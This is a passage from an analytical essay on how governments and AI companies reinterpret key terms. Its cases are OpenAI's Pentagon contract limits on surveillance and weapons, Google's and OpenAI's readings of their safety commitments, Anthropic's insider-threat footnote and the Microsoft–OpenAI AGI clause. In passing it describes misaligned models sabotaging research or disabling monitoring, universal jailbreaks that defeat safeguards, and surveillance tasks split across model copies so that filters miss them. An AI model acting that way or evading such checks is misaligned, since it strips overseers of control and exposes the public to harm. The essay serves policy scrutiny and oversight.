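The Pentagon promised to follow the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other rules that already bound it when handling "private information" in intelligence work. The contract also bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

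A government lawyer could dispute nearly every word of this, though an ordinary reader would think it stopped the Pentagon from using the model to examine the movements of the engineer in Ohio and her neighbours. The Defense Intelligence Agency believes it can buy phone location records without a warrant, so it may not regard them as "private information", as Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* points out. Monitoring is arguably not "unconstrained" if any rule applies to it. The NSA's bulk phone records programme had many rules and still covered most of the country's calls. "As consistent with these authorities" is garbled, but it seems to refer to existing law.

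That weekend Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress otherwise in 2021. Mulligan also conceded to Transformer that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying such data, but maintained, without identifying the clause, that the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance "a binding condition of use".

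Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, made a better argument when he said that the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data from brokers and that both sides interpreted it this way. American courts generally enforce a meaning that both parties had in mind, even if the contract expresses it poorly. But OpenAI would need evidence that the Pentagon's negotiators had agreed, which a post by an OpenAI employee does not provide.

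A company spokesperson added that the military could not analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI policy lead, replied that a statement with so many modifiers was not a complete prohibition. "Bulk" is a particularly bad choice because US intelligence policy defines it so narrowly. OpenAI soon stopped defending the text. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, accepted that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered".

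### The March additions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract, and the two sides agreed on a ban and an explanation of it. Under the ban, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the explanation, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* reported at the time that neither side had formally signed the new language.

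This is a strong promise if read in the ordinary way. It leaves out the word "mass", so it protects a single person as well as a whole city. It covers using purchased records as well as buying them, which is close to what Anthropic asked for and the Pentagon refused.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new text was an improvement "if executed in good faith". Carson wrote that current law lets intelligence agencies analyse purchased data about Americans, so a ban on doing it with OpenAI's models would be a new and needed restriction. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, also considered the surveillance language significantly better than February's. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon general counsel to see how much a hostile reader could weaken the promise.

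Carson's imaginary counsel starts with "surveillance". Because the ban cites FISA, the counsel gives the word its FISA meaning, roughly the interception of communications with a device. Searching purchased location records would then not be surveillance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the gloss describes surveillance by "procurement", and buying records does not intercept communications. The FISA meaning would therefore leave that wording with no effect. Courts dislike readings that do this to an express provision, as the builder Korte found in its dispute over chilled water pipes.

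Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, raised a related doubt, because the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data and does not include searching data it already holds. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the clause contains the word "use", and that an agency uses purchased records when it searches them.

"Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder for the counsel to narrow because they have no settled legal meaning he can borrow. He argues that both words imply persistence, and that tracking also requires a particular person. On his reading, asking the model who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March would be neither. This is probably the best of the narrow readings, because the gloss would still prohibit something. An analyst could not follow a named American through purchased records for a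 month, but could ask a thousand separate questions about who was at a given place.

Most critics have focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Suppose an analyst at a military command asks the model to list every phone that came near a foreign suspect during his visit to Ohio. The model lists 300 phones and the address where each is kept overnight. Because the analyst was investigating the suspect, the department can call any tracking of Americans incidental. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warned that the qualifier could "swallow the prohibition" by making compliance depend on how the department describes a task. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent of those users were American, the command acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably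 without deliberately tracking any of them.

Earlier disputes produced different answers on whether a known side effect counts as intended. Judge Bates thought it did when he ruled on the NSA's collection of domestic messages in 2011, and by that standard the search in Ohio is also intentional. Under the 2002 torture memo, knowing that a side effect would occur was not enough for specific intent. The published contract does not specify which standard applies.

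"Consistent with applicable laws" could simply reinforce the ban, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman leans towards the second reading, because the rest of the agreement defines its limits by reference to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. The gloss's mention of commercial data is evidence against that reading. The department thinks it may lawfully buy and analyse such data, so there would be no reason to mention it if the ban covered only illegal surveillance.

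"Personal or identifiable information" ought to cover location records, even though brokers often label a phone with a random number instead of its owner's name. "Identifiable" ordinarily includes data that someone could link to a person, and a phone that spends every night at the same house is not hard to link to its owner. A government lawyer could still say that the records identify nobody until somebody makes that link.

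Finally, Carson's counsel likes the phrase "the Department understands" because it is weaker than "this limitation prohibits". A department can claim that its understanding has changed. In court, though, the phrase might help OpenAI, since it records what the Pentagon took the ban to mean when agreeing to it.

OpenAI mostly answers these doubts by saying that the amendment settles them. Altman said the company wanted to make the point "especially clear", but its post defines none of the disputed words. In September its spokesman said the limit ruled out "mass domestic surveillance". That restored the word "mass", which the March text had dropped, and a lawyer could quote him to argue for a narrower reading.

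The amendment probably forbids some conduct that the law allows, such as building a file on a named American from purchased records. It is much less clear that it forbids one large search of everyone's records, the kind of search people feared. The engineer may therefore be safer from an analyst who knows her name than from one who is searching the records of everyone in Ohio.

### When policy "requires human control"

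The March additions did not change the weapons clause. OpenAI's announced red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract only bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The weapons clause looks like a complete ban to someone who assumes that American rules always require human control, but a government lawyer will ask which rule requires it. Astral Codex Ten identified no statute that specifically regulates autonomous weapons, only the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials distinguish judgment from control, and their delegation in Geneva rejected the phrase "human control" the same month OpenAI amended its contract. Under that distinction, the directive never triggers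 the ban.

OpenAI could reply that the clause would then have almost no effect, and that a court should give it some by treating the judgment requirement as a form of human control. That argument is reasonable, but winning it would gain OpenAI very little. The department could still decide that the officer who sent out the tank-hunting drone had exercised an appropriate level of judgment. It could also say that a model steering the drone was carrying out the officer's order and so was not directing anything "independently".

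The directive might still trigger the ban in marginal cases. A commander who used a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without new approval would break the directive, and arguably the contract if OpenAI's model was choosing the targets. Likewise, guns that defend ships and bases avoid senior review only if an operator supervises them, which looks like a requirement for human control. But the department can remove that requirement by putting the gun through the review. The clause therefore seems to restrict the department mainly when it is already breaking its own rules.

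OpenAI's third red line has the same structure. It bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". If no law or policy requires a person to approve a risk score, the clause does not stop the model from assigning one.

One sentence in the paragraph requires, without any such condition, that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing in realistic settings before the military deploys it. This could keep a badly made weapon out of use, but the department could still deploy a weapon with any degree of autonomy if it passed the tests.

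### Whether today's rules are locked in

OpenAI wrote that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes could not loosen the limits. This would solve the main problem with incorporation by reference, but the published text gives the claim little support.

Only the weapons directive carries a date, 25 January 2023. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the date suggested that the contract was tied to that version of the directive. But in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she called this limited support for the broader claim that the contract freezes the other rules too. A drafter who wanted to freeze them would normally write "as in effect on" a stated day. The contract instead refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives",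 which most lawyers would take to mean those that apply when the military uses the system.

The years in the contract's references to the FISA Act "of 1978" and the National Security Act "of 1947" are part of the statutes' names and don't fix which version applies. If they did, the contract would incorporate FISA without Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, and nobody can have intended that.

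Mulligan said OpenAI had intended "all lawful purposes" to mean purposes that were lawful when the contract was signed. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted considered this interpretation highly unusual. An intention that OpenAI did not communicate to the Pentagon would matter little anyway.

The one date may soon matter because President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. If the new version shortens testing, OpenAI can argue that its models must still pass the 2023 tests. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons depends on undated "Department policy", so a revision that relaxed the rules on human judgment could immediately narrow the ban.

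Repeating existing law in a contract has some value, even without a freeze. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of the engineer's Fourth Amendment rights, but as Tillipman points out, it could treat the same violation as a breach of its contract.

### Who controls the filters

OpenAI's best protection may be its "safety stack", which includes training that makes a model refuse certain requests and classifiers, which are programs that check how people use the model. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over these filters, which can block a search before it happens. If OpenAI decides what the filters look for, it also decides in practice what "surveillance" means. That would give it more power to interpret the terms than Anthropic ever had on paper. thezvi argues that the March wording helps OpenAI by giving it a basis for building filters around its own reading of the ban.

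But the contract also permits use for all lawful purposes. If a filter blocks a lawful search, the published text does not establish whether the filter or the permission prevails. Hegseth's January memo told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Those constraints could include filters as well as contract terms. Altman's remarks to employees suggest that OpenAI has no enforceable right to keep such a filter in place. According to Tillipman, he told them that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

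In September, documents from a freedom of information lawsuit added to the doubts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of the contract, labelled P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI replied that it had rejected the refusal language, that the Pentagon had removed it, and that the released text was an earlier draft.

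The Pentagon's lawyers made OpenAI's account hard to check. The lawsuit had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department attorney first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told Biddle to disregard that because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". OpenAI's account may well be right, since the companies and the Pentagon were still negotiating that month. But a duty to minimize refusals would badly weaken "full discretion", and only the final contract can show that no such duty exists.

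Filters can also fail without anyone overriding them. Transformer notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, for every system it tested. Understanding AI describes a simpler problem, which is that an agency would naturally divide a large surveillance programme among many copies of the model, and a copy matching two columns of phone numbers might be unable to tell what the numbers were for.

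### Cloud access, cleared staff and termination

OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices such as drones. It argues that the contract therefore cannot lead to a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. But software on a distant server can steer a drone over a radio link, as a human pilot does. Jamming the link would defeat such a weapon, so an army has a practical reason to want the model on board, and the restriction helps to that extent. It does not limit surveillance, since people commonly analyse large files of location records in the cloud.

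The company also relies on engineers with security clearances who work alongside the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amended contract dated 27 February under which these engineers help government staff set up and use the system, and may serve at combatant commands. They might notice a surveillance programme, but their job is to make the system work for the customer, and an engineer who exposed a classified programme could lose their career or face prosecution. The contract also has a "System Oversight" section that could set out OpenAI's real powers, but the government redacted all of it.

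OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but by then the search or strike would already have happened. The termination right may also be narrower than OpenAI suggests. The 2025 awards that this deal expanded were "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the normal federal procurement rules. According to Tillipman, the parties to such an agreement have only the termination rights and dispute procedures they negotiated. OpenAI has not published those.

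Vague wording makes the threat to terminate less credible. OpenAI would have to be confident that a judge would agree with its reading of "intentionally", because a company that terminates the contract and then loses in court may owe damages. It would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI announced in March that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. Laperruque doubted much of the surveillance wording but thought this restriction was meaningful, given the NSA's history and the intelligence agencies' eagerness to buy data. It is also easier to apply than a ban on "surveillance", because people can tell whether a user works for the NSA without first agreeing on what a term means.

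However, the quoted contract language does not contain the exclusion, and the February text has a paragraph on "intelligence activities". Laperruque asked what would happen in a joint task force that included NSA staff, or if an intelligence agency asked another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. The exclusion also might not cover Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app data, because it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. Altman described the exclusion as lasting only until the parties agreed to "a follow-on modification", so OpenAI and the Pentagon can lift it without telling anyone else.

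### Google, xAI and the others

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. The known details of the other deals suggest that most companies got, or accepted, weaker terms.

In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The reported terms include language on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that the terms also give Google no veto over how the government uses the models and require it to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI claims to control its own filters, whereas under Google's terms the Pentagon can interpret the limits and then have Google change the software to match.

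Woo reported during the negotiations that Google had proposed extra contract language to restrict some uses. More than 560 Google employees urged the company's chief executive to refuse the deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. After the deal was signed, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google has kept some distance from weapons in other ways. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

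Elon Musk's xAI signed before either of them, and Understanding AI describes the deal as putting few restrictions on military use. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect say to the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." None of the xAI or Google papers that The Intercept obtained has an oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

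In May the War Department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement says the agreements are for "lawful operational use" and lists intelligence among the areas they support. It does not mention any company's red lines.

The same standard may spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a contract clause that would require vendors to allow use for any lawful government purpose. Tillipman reports that the draft would also bar AI systems from refusing an analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The vendor could not then use its filters to enforce a red line that went beyond the law.

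## AI companies interpreting their own safety commitments

AI companies have also accepted red lines on their own conduct. They have promised governments and the public that they will test powerful models, report the results and add safeguards as the models become more dangerous. The company is the constrained party, but it has often written the promise itself, and its own staff are the first to decide what the words mean.

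### Google's "experimental" release

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, and let anyone use it for free. Google published nothing about safety testing. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

In the 2023 commitments, the companies agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases of models more powerful than those then available. In Seoul they agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system", and to be open about how they did it, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets. Neither text set a deadline for publishing after a release.

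Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety, because Google considered the model an "experimental" release. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, includes the remark in its timeline. There is a practical case for waiting, since a developer still adjusting a model may have to repeat its tests, and a report on a version that lasts six weeks soon goes out of date.

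The commitments made no exception for models labeled "experimental." The label did not reduce how many people could use or misuse the model. If it were enough to postpone a report, a company could postpone any report by calling the model experimental.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, published on 16 April 2025, put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was "made generally available". In May, Google updated the card to cover a newer version and added a footnote to distinguish the two. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the model that the April card had called "Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", so Google had evidently been able to write a card for an experimental model.

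Google also said it would publish a full report only "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, worried that this might excuse Google from reporting separately on versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Fortune noted that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that April because the company labeled it "not a frontier model".

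Google published the full Gemini report in June, when it declared the model generally available. In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust. The laboratory told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models undergo safety checks as "part of our development process", including by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

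Google has said it gave the institute the model only after the March release. Both statements can be true if "development" continued after that release. Google may still have kept the Seoul promise through its own earlier tests, because the promise did not require outside testing before release. But a "before deploying" requirement would offer no protection if a company could release a model to the public and still call it undeployed.

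The commitments set no deadline for publishing a report, so Google could fairly say that it had never promised one on launch day. Google gave the model's "experimental" status as the reason it had no model card, but didn't explicitly present this as an interpretation of its commitments. If it were one, it would redefine a promise about public releases to exclude a model released free to the public.

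### OpenAI's safeguards for a hacking-capable model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do when a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. It defines two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", and lists the relevant abilities, risks and safeguards in a table. For a model with High cyber capability, the table requires protection against misuse by hackers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging the company's research or disabling its monitoring software.

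On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes how OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, reviewing actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it must show that its safeguards are sufficient.

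OpenAI argued that it did not need such a report. The table's risk column describes how a model could escape the company's control "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column does not repeat that condition. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous". Its "intended meaning" was that only models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy needed the misalignment safeguards, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy.

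Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't "look ambiguous" to him. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, this would have been an argument about a voluntary policy. The law requires large AI companies to publish frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies must follow their frameworks and may not make misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can run into millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically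 lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed, but not violate it or lie about it. The law therefore holds each company to a text the company writes itself, and the layout of OpenAI's table could determine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. Under its procedure, staff identify the ways a listed harm could come about and then find safeguards for each. The High cyber row lists only one harm that a misaligned model might cause, and that harm requires autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long, the safeguards would seem to have nothing to prevent. Some readers may also have had doubts before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from around the time the company published the framework, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards.

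An appendix to the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the company would back with tests of long-range autonomy. On the critics' reading, every model with High cyber capability would need a misalignment case, and OpenAI could make that case by showing that the model lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, only models that already had long-range autonomy would need a case, so this claim would almost never be available. The claim would have no use elsewhere in the main table either, because no other High row calls for misalignment safeguards.

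A separate table in the framework also proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any category. If the cyber row applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that table. But the table calls its measures a "potential response", so OpenAI could say that the cyber row makes the report mandatory.

The two readings also differ on what OpenAI had to prove. On the critics' reading, it could release the model for large-scale use by its staff only after showing that the model lacked autonomy or that other safeguards were good enough. The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests, which its internal experts found reassuring. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated attack scenarios at least once, and OpenAI described its performance in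 the system card as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, run by the security firm Irregular.

OpenAI had treated the model's cyber capability as High because it could not rule that out. It was less cautious about autonomy, which it treated as absent although it had no good way to measure it. Anthropic similarly found with Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out one of its own thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying solely on its subjective assessments.

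Someone who read only the main table could reasonably be unsure which reading was right, but anyone who also read the appendix would probably side with the critics. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Instead, it announced its intended meaning in the safety report for the model that complied only under the narrower reading, and left the rewording to a future version of the framework. This looks more like redefining a term than resolving a real ambiguity, even if OpenAI's staff sincerely remembered intending the narrower meaning.

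OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations under the framework. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, which gives an outsider some power to challenge the company, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

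Even a strict enforcer can hold a company only to what it has promised in its framework. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows, and they reached the conclusion stated in the title.

### Anthropic's footnote about insiders

Anthropic changed the text of its commitment shortly before having to meet it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The policy requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, and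 the attackers it covers include criminal hackers, corporate spies and "internal employees".

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 standard. Previously, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3.

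Suppose an engineer who maintains the servers that run Claude decides, without any government involvement, to sell the weights to a rival company. Under the old wording, she was an internal employee and the explicit exclusion did not apply to her. Under the new wording, she falls outside the standard because the policy treats employees with access to "systems that process model weights" as sophisticated. "Sophisticated" here describes access rather than skill, its usual meaning, so an engineer of modest ability can qualify. The standard still covers theft by a sales colleague without that access, though he would find it much harder.

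Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Stopping a trusted employee from abusing access she needs for her job is one of the harder problems in security, and a company might sensibly leave it to a later standard. Anthropic had also not established that Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy lets it deploy a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed", and that adopting the standard early gave it time to refine the protections.

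Critics replied that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. They also pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees had access to the systems, or exactly which systems counted. The change was fairly small if only a few dozen people had access, but if most of the engineers did, the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

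Anthropic amended this commitment openly. It changed the wording, dated the change and described the earlier exclusion, so critics could compare the versions and object within days. However, they could not block the change, because Anthropic had made the promise on its own and could revise it without anyone else's consent.

Another of Anthropic's amendments was harder to notice. The 2023 version of the policy promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time the company reached ASL-3, but Anthropic had not publicly done so when it released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history did not explicitly mention that the promise had been removed, although a marked-up comparison linked from the same page discussed it.

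### Who could declare AGI

Microsoft was in a better position than the public to bargain over a company's key term, because it had a contract and a great deal of money at stake. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights only to OpenAI technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

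VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI was the constrained party because it had to share its technology until it built AGI, but its own board could declare that the obligation did not cover a new system.

The definition left the board a lot of room, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. A system that outperformed people at every office job but could not repair a pipe might meet the definition if work were measured by wages but not if it were measured by hours. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a report that the companies agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest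 investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than valuable work, but a system's ability to earn them in future is still a matter of opinion.

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how close AGI was, and each company's view matched its financial interest. OODA Loop's *OpenAI-Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* summarises reporting that OpenAI's executives, including Sam Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical, and his company wanted to remove the AGI clause.

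On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a compromise. OpenAI could still make the initial declaration that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it (Microsoft, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The companies also made the declaration less consequential by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. Their new agreement on 27 April 2026 went further.

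| What Microsoft received | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Until 2032, even after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

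The April announcement makes the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the companies had eliminated it. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

The clause was ambiguous, because informed people could apply the 2019 definition to the same system and disagree. OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with this through open amendments that both accepted, rather than by OpenAI declaring AGI on its own reading, and apparently the panel never had to rule. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that a different disagreement prompted the final renegotiation, because Microsoft thought OpenAI's plan to offer products through Amazon's cloud service might violate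 their existing contract.

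## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with their AGI clause by rewriting it together. In most of the other cases the constrained party gained room without asking the other side, though legislators or negotiators had sometimes already given it the wording it needed. Six methods recur:

- moving the moment at which an act counts, as when the Pentagon's 1982 rule let the NSA store an email without having "collected" it;
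- tying the ban to intent, as in Section 702, which stops the NSA from "intentionally" targeting Americans but not from obtaining what they write to its targets;
- defining the forbidden thing so narrowly that nothing in existence qualifies, as British doctrine did with "autonomous" weapons;
- swapping a strong word for a weaker one, as in Geneva, where "negotiate" became "elaborate";
- defining the limit by rules the constrained party can change, as in OpenAI's weapons clause, which depends on "Department policy";
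- keeping the interpretation secret, as with "relevant", which covered everyone's phone records for seven years before the public found out.

Swapping words in open talks differs from redefining them, but it makes redefinition less necessary. A government that has promised only "appropriate" human judgment has little need to give the term an unusual meaning. Secrecy also differs from redefinition, but it keeps a weak interpretation away from people who could refute it. The 2002 torture memo was secret, and it also used a narrow definition of "severe" and a demanding test of intent.

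In the table, the operative reading is the one the constrained party acted on or defended.

| Key term | Ordinary reading | Operative reading | Who held interpretive authority | How the reading came to light | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Collected" (Pentagon, 1982) | Gathered or stored | Received for use by an employee, in readable form | Defense Department | Public regulation; staff handbook released in 2014 | Mostly, by the department in 2016 |
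| "Target" (Section 702) | Anyone whose messages an agency seeks out | The user of a selector the agency has tasked | Intelligence agencies, under court review | Official reports and court opinions | No |
| "Relevant" (Section 215) | Connected to a particular investigation | Everyone's call records | Government lawyers and a secret court | Leak, 2013 | Yes, by an appeals court and Congress in 2015 |
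| "Bulk" (US policy, 2014) | In large quantities | In large quantities, without selection terms | The President | Published directive | No |
| "ABM system" (1972 treaty) | Any defence against strategic missiles | For the ban on testing, only 1972 technology | Reagan administration | Television broadcast, 1985 | In practice within days; formally in 1993 |
| "Severe" pain (torture statute) | Pain that is hard to endure | Pain like that of organ failure or death | Office of Legal Counsel | Leak, 2004 | Definition in 2004; permission for harsh techniques in 2009 |
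| "Autonomous" (Britain, 2011) | Able to choose and attack targets alone | Able to understand higher-level intent | Defence Ministry | Published doctrine | In effect, by 2022 |
| "Appropriate" human judgment (Pentagon, 2012) | A real human decision about each attack | Whatever level suits the mission | Defense Department | Published directive | No |
| "Mass surveillance" (Anthropic talks) | Monitoring large groups without suspicion | Only surveillance that is already illegal | The Pentagon, in practice | Public statements and court-released emails | Untested, because the talks failed |
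| "Surveillance" (OpenAI contract) | Any use of the model to track Americans | Unknown | The Pentagon, unless OpenAI's filters prevail | Only excerpts are public | Unknown |
| "Public release" (Google) | Any model the public can use | Perhaps not an "experimental" one | Google | Executive's remark to a reporter | Full report followed in June 2025 |
| "High" cyber capability (OpenAI) | Enough by itself to require misalignment safeguards | Not enough without long-range autonomy | OpenAI | The model's own safety report, 2026 | No |
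| "Sophisticated" insider (Anthropic) | An unusually skilled one | Any employee with access to systems that process the weights | Anthropic | Dated amendment, 2025 | No known reversal |
| "AGI" (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Disputed | None, because OpenAI never declared it | OpenAI's board, later an expert panel | Not applicable | Companies dropped the clause in 2026 |

Five of these readings were later reversed. The governments that had adopted them gave up four, and a court rejected the fifth, "relevant". The two readings that leaked were reversed quickly, "severe" within weeks and "relevant" within two years. Readings that were public from the start mostly lasted much longer, and three of them still stand. The missile defence reading is the exception, because Moscow, NATO allies and the Senate all objected at once. One explanation is that governments publish only the readings they can defend.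 Another is that a published definition rarely causes a scandal, so nobody with power over the agency gets round to challenging it.

### Working on the words

McBarnet studied how companies avoid tax and accounting rules, and found something close to redefinition. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) calls it "creative compliance": keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its policy. This happens because law is always open to more than one interpretation, and because some people with good lawyers treat the law as "a material to be worked on" instead of a policy to respect.

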